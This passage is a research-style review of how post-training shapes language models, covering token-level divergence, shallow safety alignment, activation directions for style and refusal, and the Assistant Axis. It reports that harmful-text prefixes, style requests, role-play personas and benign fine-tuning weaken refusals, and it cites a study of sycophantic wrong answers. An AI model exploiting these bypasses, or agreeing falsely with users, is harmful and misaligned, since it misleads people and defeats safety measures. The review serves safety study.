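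For "Certainly", the sum is 0.90 × log(0.90 / 0.01) + 0.10 × log(0.10 / 0.99) = 3.82, using natural logarithms. The models agree on one token in three. "Certainly" accounts for 87 per cent of the total divergence, and the models hardly differ on "Paris", the only token that answers the question.

Rank agreement can miss real changes. If post-training raises the probability of the base model's top-ranked token from 0.40 to 0.95, its rank stays at 1, but it will appear more than twice as often in sampled replies. The KL divergence is 0.70, higher than for the exclamation mark in the table.

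Both measures also depend on the text so far. After "Certainly!", a base model is more likely to continue like an assistant, because texts that start this way usually do. Low divergence late in a reply therefore shows that the base model can continue in the assistant's style, but not that it would have adopted that style on its own.

### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared tuned models with their base models on 1,000 instructions. They called a position "unshifted" if the tuned model's token ranked first in the base model, "marginal" if it ranked second or third, and "shifted" if it ranked lower. On average, 77.7 per cent of tokens were unshifted and 14.5 per cent were marginal, leaving 7.8 per cent shifted. The paper also gives a shifted share of 5 to 7 per cent for its three pairs of Llama 2 and Mistral models. These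 figures don't quite match, but both are small.

Many of the shifted tokens set the reply's tone or organised it, such as "Thank" and "Great" in opening courtesies, "Here" and "1" before lists, and the first part of "Remember" before a closing reminder. Others belonged to refusals and cautions, such as "sorry", "cannot" and "However". Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. The two models differed most at the start of a reply and less as it went on. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice ranked within the base model's top five on average.

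A small share of shifted tokens can make a large difference to style, because stylistic markers are rare. If 6 per cent of tokens shift, a 300-token reply contains 18 shifted tokens, enough for a greeting, several transitions and a closing offer. Lin and colleagues count safety disclaimers as stylistic tokens, so their totals don't separate the effect of safety tuning from that of the rest of post-training.

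*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the narrowing of choices directly by comparing the "branching factor" of base and tuned Llama models. The branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a model choosing among five equally likely tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 5. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which includes a later account of the same work, reports that base models start with many plausible continuations, while post-training sharply concentrates probability early in the output. However, the tuned models' prompts included the chat template, which can reduce variety on its own, so some of the early narrowing may come from the template.

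### A refusal decided in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used the same method on 330 harmful instructions, comparing the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The tuned Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time, and the tuned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7 per cent of the time. On harmful answers written by another model, the KL divergence between each base model and its tuned version was much higher for the first few tokens than for the rest.

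The base models had evidently learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal. When they wrote the whole reply themselves, Llama produced harmful output for 68.6 per cent of the instructions and Gemma for 85.4 per cent. When the researchers began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 per cent without any further training. Safety tuning could therefore achieve most of its effect by making a refusal's opening words more likely.

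Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it has few chances to learn to recover from one.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues deliberately created such examples. In each "safety recovery example", the reply begins as a harmful answer, then breaks off into a refusal. They trained the tuned Llama further on 256 of these, with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before the refusal, and mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve its usual behaviour. The new model diverged more from the base model at later positions, and its safety tuning was harder to bypass through inputs or sampling settings. Its replies were almost as good as before, winning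 49.5 per cent of comparisons with a reference model's replies, down from 51.8 per cent.

They also tried to protect the opening during later fine-tuning by penalising changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to the rest. Fine-tuning on a harmless summarisation dataset had raised the tuned Llama's rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. With the penalty, the rate rose only to 3.2 per cent, and the summaries scored nearly as well (50.1, against 51.7 without it). This is good evidence that the opening matters, because the model learned a new task without losing much safety when its first tokens stayed nearly the same.

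### Why safety training stays near the start

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that training concentrates on the opening of a reply because language models tend to continue a text consistently in topic and style. They took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two base Llama models gave each next token. For both kinds of reply, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off.

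Supervised fine-tuning changes a model most where its predictions are poor. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. For example, if the base model gives a refusal's first word a probability of 0.01 and a later word 0.95, the gradients have sizes 0.99 and 0.05. Fine-tuning therefore changes the model's predictions little after the opening.

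Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this argument that also covers DPO. The proof assumes that late tokens are almost certain, but the measured probabilities were closer to 0.5, so the proof describes an idealised case. They defend the comparison by arguing that 0.5 is a high probability for any one word, because ordinary prose has many equally good next words.

Newer training methods can extend the effect of safety training beyond the first few tokens of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression across three models averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a staged training schedule. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment before it decides how to respond. The model's divergence from its untuned version was spread over the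 assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Large divergence thus seems to occur near the decision, wherever training places it.

A model can also continue a harmful answer while its activations still distinguish that answer from a harmless one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this difference grows clearer deeper into a reply, and that inserting the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn makes it easiest to detect.

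### Style after the opening

A model makes stylistic choices throughout a reply. It can start a list halfway through, add a transition at each new paragraph and end with an offer of help. Lin and colleagues found shifted tokens in all these places, although the largest shifts come early.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, compared the most probable token under a base model and under its ordinary tuned version. The two tokens differed less often later in a reply, but the differences were spread fairly evenly within each sentence.

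Reasoning models show a stronger recurring pattern. Li and colleagues compared the token choices in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's output with those of much smaller Qwen models. Disagreement with the small base and chat models fell to about 20 per cent of positions early in the output, then rose and stayed near 30 per cent. It was especially common at the start of sentences, where the reasoning model often wrote "wait", "perhaps" or "alternatively". The rate dropped from about 40 to 15 per cent over the first few tokens of a sentence. The size difference is probably not the main cause, because a small reasoning model with similar training disagreed with the large one much less.

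If refusal is decided at the start and style recurs throughout, a reply that doesn't open with a refusal may still have the assistant's style. Most of the positions where safety tuning changed the model are in the opening, while the transitions, lists and closing offer of help come later. A harmful answer could therefore have the same layout and friendly tone as gardening advice.

The prediction is less certain than the contrast suggests, because the tuned and base models also differ less in style after the opening. At most later positions, the base model would have chosen the same token, so much of the later style may come from consistency with the earlier text. If so, a reply will probably continue in an assistant's voice if it begins that way, but may not switch to it after beginning in another voice.

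Qi and colleagues' measurements don't resolve this, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, itself a tuned model, wrote the harmful answers they used. The Llama and Gemma models were therefore both continuing an assistant's text, and their low divergence at later positions doesn't show what either would do with text in another style.

The finding may also apply less well to newer assistants such as GPT-5, which can partly answer a borderline request without opening with a refusal. The choice of what to withhold may occur at several points in the reply. Outsiders can't measure where those points are because GPT-5 has no public base version.

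### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues saw their results as strong support for the hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023) that a model's abilities come from pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it a format. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant. LIMA's training set had 1,000 examples, with varied questions but answers in a uniform style.

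Lin and colleagues gave base models a system prompt and three example answers, without changing the weights. The answers affirmed the question, listed detailed points and ended with a summary and a caution. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or outperformed their tuned versions in tests of qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The prompt alone brought out much of the assistant's manner, at least in models of that period.

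The main objection is that post-training also improves a model's abilities. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that improvements in task-specific style and formatting levelled off after about 100 examples, but performance on tasks such as mathematics kept rising with more data, following a power law, because the model reasoned better. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separates the two effects by defining superficial knowledge as what a base model can gain from changes to its final output layer alone. Those changes produced more structured answers, for instance by making a reply start with "To find", but weren't enough for good performance on reasoning tasks.

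The token counts are also weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they seem, because a few changed tokens can have large effects. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Two trained versions of Qwen2.5 32B showed almost no divergence from the base model at more than 83 and 98 per cent of token positions, respectively. By Lin's reasoning, that training would look even more superficial than ordinary post-training.

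The Alibaba team then had the base model solve competition mathematics problems, but replaced its tokens with those of the more lightly changed version where the two diverged most. Replacing under 4 per cent of tokens raised accuracy from about 8 to 25 per cent, the trained model's level. Replacing about 5 per cent of the trained model's tokens with base tokens brought its accuracy back down. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable and might have seemed interchangeable with the originals to a reader, so a token that seems purely stylistic can redirect the reasoning that follows it.

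The team found that supervised fine-tuning shifted far more positions and raised divergence across the whole reply. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) likewise reports larger shifts from supervised fine-tuning than from reinforcement learning. The share of changed tokens thus depends heavily on the training method and is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

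Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend a more precise version. They measure how much information someone must add to a model to make it perform a task well. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, this is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

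C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes many complex tasks achievable with short programs, which can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. Without help, none of the three base models tested scored above 29.6 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent.

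This version is consistent with the critics' results, because reaching a very high score may take much more information. It also gives post-training a clear role. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. Part of that difference could come from the post-training data, which included the training material for these tests. The measured lengths are only upper limits, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

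But the new definition no longer mentions format or manner, and the main experiments cover mathematics, translation and instruction following. They support the claim that small additions can bring out existing abilities, but they don't settle whether post-training mainly teaches style. The two sides disagree less about style than about reasoning. The critics also find that format changes after only a few examples, so an assistant's general layout and tone may be easy to teach even if the rest of post-training is not superficial.

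### When a style of request weakens safety

Models may also learn to associate certain styles with harmless requests. *When Style Breaks Safety* tested 36 tuned models on 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks, with and without the wording that specified a format or style. With that wording, 32 of the 36 complied more often, and the difference across all the models was statistically significant (p = 0.0002). The difference was not significantly related to a model's size or release date.

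The OLMo models' public training data suggest a possible reason. Phrases about style that made these models more likely to comply were also more common in the instructions used to tune them. Such phrases generally had a larger effect in models whose attention weights, which determine how much each token influences the others, were higher for the style wording than for the harmful content. That correlation was moderate, at 0.46, and researchers disagree about how well attention weights explain a model's behaviour.

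The researchers then tested the association by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, which was already a tuned model, on 1,000 harmless instructions. The tasks stayed the same, but some versions asked for lists, some for poems, some for a variety of styles and some for no particular style. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and the researchers removed any with safety-related content.

Every version of the training data made Llama more likely to comply with harmful requests. The increase was largest when a request used the same style as the training data, and smallest overall after training on varied styles. Mixing in the plain versions of the instructions greatly reduced the increase. Whether the style wording came at the start or end of an instruction made little difference, so the model was probably responding to the requested style rather than to a fixed opening phrase.

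As a remedy, the researchers added the 50 style-matched safety examples described earlier. They compared this with several alternatives, including 50 safety examples in their original mix of styles and Qi and colleagues' limits on changes to the opening tokens. The table shows the change in Llama's rate of harmful compliance, in percentage points, for five of the six styles tested.

| Style | No protection | Safety examples in mixed styles | Safety examples in matching style | Limits on opening tokens |
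|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 | +0.5 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| News stories | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 | −1.0 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 | −6.5 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 | +0.2 |

With matching examples, harmful compliance ended below its starting level in all 18 combinations of three models and six styles. However, users request these styles, and the experiment doesn't test whether safety is tied to habits such as using "delve" or closing with an offer.

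The limits on opening tokens also kept Llama's safety almost unchanged while letting it learn much of the new style. A judge compared its answers with GPT-4o's on harmless requests in the trained style. Across the six styles, Llama's win rate rose by an average of 6.6 points with the limits, 8.9 with matching safety examples and 9.4 with no protection. The method wasn't always reliable, and harmful compliance rose by 26.7 points in one combination with Gemma 3. But Llama's results, like the token-level evidence, suggest that a model can learn to write quite differently after the opening while the first few tokens still protect its refusals.

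## What internal activations show about style and refusal

Assistant style and refusal can appear at different points in a reply and still come from the same change in a model's weights. Researchers look for a common source in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If style and refusal depend on the same activation pattern, suppressing it should weaken both.

### How to find a direction

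A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model updates this vector, called the residual stream, by adding another vector to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. A property such as sentiment often varies along a single direction in the space of possible vectors.

Researchers usually find the direction for a property by recording activations for texts that have it and texts that lack it, averaging each set, and subtracting one average from the other. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. In a model with only two numbers per token, the average activation might be (5, 2) for the tuned version and (2, −2) for the base version. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8).

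The projection x · v measures how far an activation x extends along v. For x = (4, 3), it is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. Subtracting that much of v removes the direction from the activation:

new x = x − α(x · v)v

With α = 1, the new activation is (1.12, −0.84). Its projection on v is zero, and its component perpendicular to v is unchanged. A smaller α removes only part of the component along v.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 (1/√4096) of zero, so even a small value can reflect a real relationship.

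### Removing the difference between tuned and base models

After comparing base and tuned text, Anand and colleagues ran a second experiment to look for the difference inside the models. The base and tuned versions of a model each wrote continuations for the same 25 prompts, five from each domain. At each layer, the researchers averaged each version's activations over the tokens it wrote and subtracted the base average from the tuned one, which gave one candidate direction. They removed each candidate in turn while the tuned model wrote, and kept the one that most reduced the share of texts Pangram flagged. They then removed that direction while the model wrote continuations for 500 new prompts, without changing its weights.

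The detectors are used here to measure the effect of removing the direction. A large fall in detection means that the direction helps produce whatever the detectors respond to, because removing a direction that merely accompanied the assistant's style would leave the style in place. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of texts flagged for eight of the eleven models.

| Tuned model | Pangram | Binoculars |
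|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −98.0 | −20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −95.6 | −58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −87.2 | −26.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −73.2 | −26.4 |
| Mistral 7B | −36.4 | −42.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −9.8 | −3.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −6.0 | +8.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −5.8 | +12.2 |

The share of text that Pangram flagged fell by more than 70 percentage points for seven of the eleven models. Binoculars, which was not used to choose the direction, also flagged less text from nine of them.

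As a control, the researchers removed five random directions, one at a time, from each of four of the models. The most effective removal lowered Pangram's rate by only 1.6 points, while removing the tuned-minus-base direction lowered it by 69.8 to 99.2 points on the same prompts. So removing an arbitrary direction isn't enough to produce the effect. But this is a fairly easy test to pass, because activations usually have only a small component along a random direction, and removing it changes little. A harder test would remove a direction that matters for something else, such as the topic of the text.

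The models' prose became plainer when the direction was removed. In a story about a storm, the tuned Qwen2.5 7B wrote "The storm was upon us, rolling in like an endless ocean of dark clouds" before the removal and "The rain came down so hard as we walked through it" after it. An opinion piece lost its rhetorical question and section heading but kept its argument. In the worst of the published examples, an essay by Llama became ungrammatical, with phrases such as "that's change".

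Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a sample of texts from 1 to 5 for fluency and relevance. Removing the direction lowered fluency by 0.76 points and relevance by 0.74 on average, but the texts still scored higher than the base models' texts, by 0.81 points for fluency and 2.22 for relevance. The removal hardly changed the detection rate of Olmo 3, one of the five models in the sample, so the loss may be larger in models whose style changed a lot. One of the paper's authors also scored 60 pairs without knowing which version wrote which text, and found a smaller loss of 0.50 points in fluency and none in relevance.

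Bad prose doesn't seem to explain most of the fall in detection, because detection dropped sharply even at a quarter of the usual strength, while the largest losses of quality came at double strength. But Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the direction isn't purely stylistic, and part of it helps a model write coherently.

### Why the effect differs between models

Removing the direction lowered the share of text that Pangram flagged by 6.0 points for Tülu 3 8B and 73.2 points for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Both come from the same base model, so the difference must come from how their developers post-trained them. Pangram still flagged 93 per cent of Tülu's altered text. Tülu evidently has the assistant's style, but no single direction found in this way accounts for much of it.

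The appendix reports the effect at three stages of Tülu's training. After supervised fine-tuning, removing the direction lowered Pangram's rate by 12 to 59 points, depending on the domain. After DPO, removing it lowered the rate by at most 12 points. After the final stage of reinforcement learning, the rate fell by 28 points for news and by no more than 1 point elsewhere. The researchers infer that supervised fine-tuning introduces the most stable part of the style.

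The figures measure how much of the style disappears when one direction is removed, not how much each stage added, so DPO may instead have strengthened Tülu's style while spreading it across more directions. Olmo 3 doesn't follow Tülu's pattern. After its supervised fine-tuning, removing the direction made Pangram flag more text in four of the five domains.

Style also appears to have more than one component within a single model. When the researchers used Pangram to choose the direction for Qwen2.5 7B, Pangram flagged 13.6 per cent of the altered text and Binoculars flagged 71.2 per cent. When they used Binoculars instead, Binoculars flagged 41.6 per cent and Pangram flagged 98.4 per cent. Each detector responds to something that the direction chosen with the other leaves largely intact.

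The subtraction also mixes several differences together. Only the tuned model's prompts used the chat template, so the direction may partly represent being in a conversation. Each model's average came from its own writing, so the direction reflects differences in what the two models wrote as well as in their weights.

Anand and colleagues used only prompts that asked for harmless writing, and didn't test whether the altered models still refused harmful requests. Their experiment gives good evidence that a large part of some models' style depends on one direction, but it doesn't show whether refusal depends on that direction too.

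### Several directions for refusal

Refusal now seems to involve several directions, rather than the single one that earlier work tied it to. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports directions that influence refusal independently of one another, although those found later in the search had weaker effects.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to right angles. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The paper explains this using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features. It found a core of features common to all kinds of refusal, plus features specific to each kind that shape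 the refusal's style. The decision to refuse and the wording of a refusal may therefore be partly separate inside the model, as they are in its text.

Recognising harm may also be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises 2025 work that found one direction for harmfulness, at the tokens of the request, and another for refusal, at the tokens just after it. A model that has stopped refusing can still represent a request as harmful, which fits what *Any-Depth Alignment* found for harmful answers.

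No published study appears to have compared the style direction with any of these refusal directions, so it is unknown whether they coincide. Their cosine similarity would be easy to compute for an open model, but a low value would be weak evidence that the two behaviours have separate causes, because the two methods would tend to give different directions even if the same part of post-training had caused both. A refusal direction is usually the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, as in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026). The model receives both kinds of prompt as an assistant in a chat, so much of the general assistant style cancels out in the subtraction. The style direction comes from comparing two models that are both writing harmless text, so it captures hardly any refusal.

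A more informative experiment would measure behaviour. Researchers could remove the style direction and count refusals of harmful requests, then weaken refusal and count style markers in the answers to harmless requests. If removing the style direction didn't change the number of refusals, and weakening refusal didn't change the number of markers, that would be strong evidence that style and refusal are separable.

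### The Assistant Axis

The closest available measurement compares refusal with a model's persona, the character whose voice and values its text expresses. To map possible personas, Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as "tutor", "lawyer", "ghost" and "leviathan". Each model answered the same 240 questions in every role, under five system prompts. Another model judged the replies, and the researchers discarded those that didn't fit the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

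Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next most, and so on. In all three models, the leading component ran from fantastical characters, such as "bard" and "ghost", to roles such as "reviewer" and "consultant". The roles' positions along it were similar across models, with a correlation above 0.92 between each pair of models. The default assistant was only 3 per cent of the range from the end near "consultant". On the next nine components, it was much closer to the middle.

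Lu and colleagues named this line of variation the Assistant Axis. For most experiments, they computed it by subtracting the role-players' average activation from the default assistant's. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading component at each model's middle layer.

Much of this structure exists before post-training. When the base version of Gemma processed the role-played replies, its leading component had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the tuned version's, so the base model represents these characters in a similar way. Because both versions were processing the same text, the result doesn't show that the base model would write like any of these characters unprompted.

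In a second, more direct test, the researchers took the axis from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base models' activations, and had the base models complete phrases such as "My job is to". The base models then described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as people with a religious purpose. This suggests that post-training builds its assistant partly from helpful people who already appear in the pretraining data. If so, some of the assistant's manner may come from them too, which would fit the resemblance between its closing offers and the ordinary speech of shop assistants.

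At moderate strength, pushing a tuned model the other way, away from the assistant, made it take on roles more fully. Qwen, which normally gave its own name when asked to act as a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. At extreme strength, Gemma and Llama shifted to mystical, theatrical prose, and Qwen sometimes did too. Playing a judge, Gemma wrote, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft".

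This prose doesn't sound like an assistant, but it is full of well-known markers. The paper prints five of Gemma's replies from this experiment. Three contain the word "tapestry", and three use a version of "not X but Y", as in "I dissect not with steel, but with observation". Gemma's normal replies to the same prompts contain neither. Lu and colleagues selected these examples and didn't count markers, but the examples suggest that a model can move a long way from the assistant persona while using some markers more often.

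Removing the tuned-minus-base direction made prose plainer, whereas pushing a model away from the assistant persona made it more ornate. The two directions therefore probably capture different things. However, the studies used different models and prompts, and pushing activations to an extreme is a more drastic change than setting one component to zero.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) measured the cosine between the Assistant Axis and a refusal direction. It was −0.118 in a Llama model and −0.060 in a Qwen model, while comparisons with random directions stayed within 0.05 of zero. The overlap may be real, but it is tiny. Even in the Llama model, removing the axis from the refusal direction would leave 99.3 per cent of that direction's length (√(1 − 0.118²)). However, the measurement covers a single layer, and later layers can combine directions that are nearly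 at right angles. Refusal may therefore still depend on persona later in the computation, as the paper's title implies.

### Distance from the assistant and harmful replies

A model's persona can change without anyone intending it. Lu and colleagues simulated hundreds of conversations between their three models and users played by other models. In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the default assistant. When a user sought emotional support or asked the model about its own nature, the model's activations moved steadily towards the other end of the axis, which the researchers call persona drift.

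The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in where the model's next reply fell on the axis. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical instructions kept the model near the assistant end, while requests for a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, moved it away. Asking for a change of style can therefore shift the activations that track the model's persona.

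To test whether this affects safety, the researchers began 2,750 conversations by combining each of the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions. They followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in how often the second reply was harmful that position on the axis accounts for, about 15 to 27 per cent. Replies near the assistant's end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

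That correlation doesn't show that distance causes harm, since a prompt to play a villain could produce both. For a causal test, Lu and colleagues prevented the activations from moving too far along the axis. Let v be the Assistant Axis and τ the lowest projection allowed. At each chosen layer, the activation h becomes

new h = h − min(h · v − τ, 0) × v

If τ is 5 and the projection is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. The researchers set τ near the assistant's average position and applied the limit to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

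They tested the limit on prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. The rate of harmful replies fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The true benefit may be a little smaller, because they used the same kinds of test to choose the best of many settings. Without the limit, the prompts had succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models, so a 60 per cent fall would still leave success rates of roughly 26 to 35 per cent.

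In a related test, the researchers pushed the models towards the assistant. Harmful replies became much less common, but refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the model still answered the question, but harmlessly. For example, when Llama played an extremist who wanted to disrupt businesses, it proposed a boycott, whereas before the push it had proposed vandalism. The axis seems to affect what kind of help a character gives more than whether the model declines, which fits the low cosine between the axis and refusal.

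### Does post-training select a character?

These results suggest that post-training selects a persona, one of the many characters a base model can voice. In ordinary text, a character's manner and values tend to go together. A patient tutor, for example, rarely gives advice on committing fraud. So changing a model's manner could change its values, or the reverse, even if nobody had trained the model to connect them.

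The account would explain why asking a model for a new voice can make it less safe. "Pirate" is one of the five roles least similar to Qwen's default assistant, so an instruction to talk like a pirate could move the model towards characters who are less careful about what they help with, as well as changing its vocabulary.

But a character's distance from the assistant is a poor guide to its values. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon produced harmful replies more often. Both presumably speak in an elevated, archaic style that an assistant wouldn't use by default. If an unusual voice were enough to weaken safety, the angel should have been about as harmful as the demon. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

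The account therefore needs more than one axis. One axis can measure how far a model has moved from its default character, but others must determine whether the new character is kind or cruel. Roles are also a poor way to separate voice from values, because a prompt to play a demon specifies both. A cleaner experiment would vary voice and values independently, for example by comparing a kind character who speaks like a pirate with a ruthless one who writes bulleted lists.

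Some earlier evidence also fits the persona account badly. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, even fine-tuning on harmless requests for lists weakened Llama's safety. Lists are typical of assistants, so it is hard to see how training on them would move a model towards a more dangerous character. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to associate list requests with harmless content.

A habit can also come from something much narrower than a whole character. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model knows the right answer to a factual question but gives a wrong one because the user suggested it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) pass on the user's opinion several layers before the model settles on an answer. Switching off those heads removed most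 of this agreement and barely affected accuracy when the user stated no opinion. Mistral and Gemma spread the same signal over more heads. The experiments measured answers, not tone, but they show that at least one trait of an agreeable assistant doesn't depend on its whole persona.

Movement along the Assistant Axis, which looks like a change of character, could also be partly a change of register, from explaining to narrating. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that separate a model's replies as an assistant from its storytelling. Strengthening or weakening these features also moved the model along a line between the assistant and role-played characters, so the two distinctions may share some mechanisms. A change of register would explain why practical questions keep a model near the assistant and requests for a literary voice move it away.

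One conversation in Lu and colleagues' study shows that persona and safety can be only loosely connected. A prompt had cast Qwen as an information broker who facilitates insider trading, and its activations moved far from the assistant's normal range while it gave unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary questions about how to research investments. As Qwen answered, its activations returned to that range, although nobody had told it to drop the role. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions, but when the user next asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in about half of the repeated runs. Returning to the assistant's range had evidently restored only some of its caution.

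## How replies read when the input gets past safety tuning

When an input alone gets past a model's safety tuning, the reply can read in one of three ways. It may read like ordinary help, with the assistant's usual lists and courtesy, and differ only in its unsafe content. It may sound like a character, such as a gleeful villain. Or it may no longer read like a reply and instead resemble a base model's text. Commenters on a forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, draw a similar distinction between an assistant that is fooled by a false story, a model that plays another character, and a model that continues arbitrary text.

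No published study appears to have counted how often each outcome occurs. Researchers usually score whether a reply complied and how useful it was, and say little about its prose.

### Unsafe content in the assistant's usual form

*Know Thy Judge* (2025), a study of automatic safety graders, prints part of a harmful reply from a test dataset. The reply starts with a general introduction, followed by a numbered list whose first item has a bold phrase and then a plain explanation. Apart from its subject, it reads like ordinary advice. The researchers told another model to rewrite such replies in other styles, including storytelling, and keep the information the same. Unsafe content can therefore appear in more than one style, but the test doesn't show which style a model would use without such instructions.

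*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examines a detector that uses only the words in a reply. The words that indicated a bypass were mostly typical of tutorials rather than harmful subjects. Refusal wording and academic explanation indicated that no bypass had occurred. Even a clear refusal looked partly like a bypass if it contained a list and a phrase such as "here are".

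The detector's results suggest that many bypassed replies keep the form of an ordinary how-to answer. This fits the token-level evidence that safety tuning mainly changes a reply's opening. But the detector was trained to separate compliance from safe output, much of which was refusals. It might give the same result for harmless instructions on descaling a kettle, so its results don't show whether a bypassed answer has more or fewer markers than a normal one.

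### Warnings in replies that comply

A model can comply and still attach a warning. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, measured how often this happens with questions about food and eating disorders. They gave 11,712 prompts to three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts mentioned an eating disorder or gave a misleading reason for asking, and some asked for a dangerously restrictive diet. A program sorted the replies into refusals, plain advice, and advice with a warning or other wording typical of refusals.

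Qwen never combined advice with a warning, and Llama did so in less than 0.1 per cent of replies. Gemma did so in 7.25 per cent of replies when both the user's situation and the request seemed harmless, but in only 0.12 per cent when both were risky. Because Gemma refused most of the risky prompts, it is fairer to compare only the replies that gave advice. The share of these with a warning fell from 7.6 to 0.7 per cent.

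A clinician who co-wrote the paper rated 268 of the replies and found all the full refusals safe. When both the situation and the request were risky, the clinician rated 68.2 per cent of Qwen's advice and 90 per cent of Llama's as unsafe, although each figure comes from at most 23 replies.

Most of the unsafe advice therefore came without a warning, but the risky prompts may not be the reason. Qwen and Llama didn't add warnings to their harmless answers either, and Sharma and colleagues found that disclaimers had almost disappeared from ordinary medical answers by 2025. Gemma's warnings did become rarer as the risk rose, possibly because it refused outright when it would otherwise have added a warning.

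*MedPRESS* (2026) tests how models respond when patients press them over several turns. Many of the unsafe answers mentioned a risk or recommended a doctor, but still told the user they could go ahead under certain conditions. When users cited articles, videos or posts, 73.4 per cent of answers were unsafe, often because the model treated a settled medical question as a balanced debate. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023) examined replies that agreed with false health claims. Among these replies, 25 per cent of ChatGPT's, 28 per cent of GPT-4's and 32 per cent of Bing's included generic advice to consult a professional.

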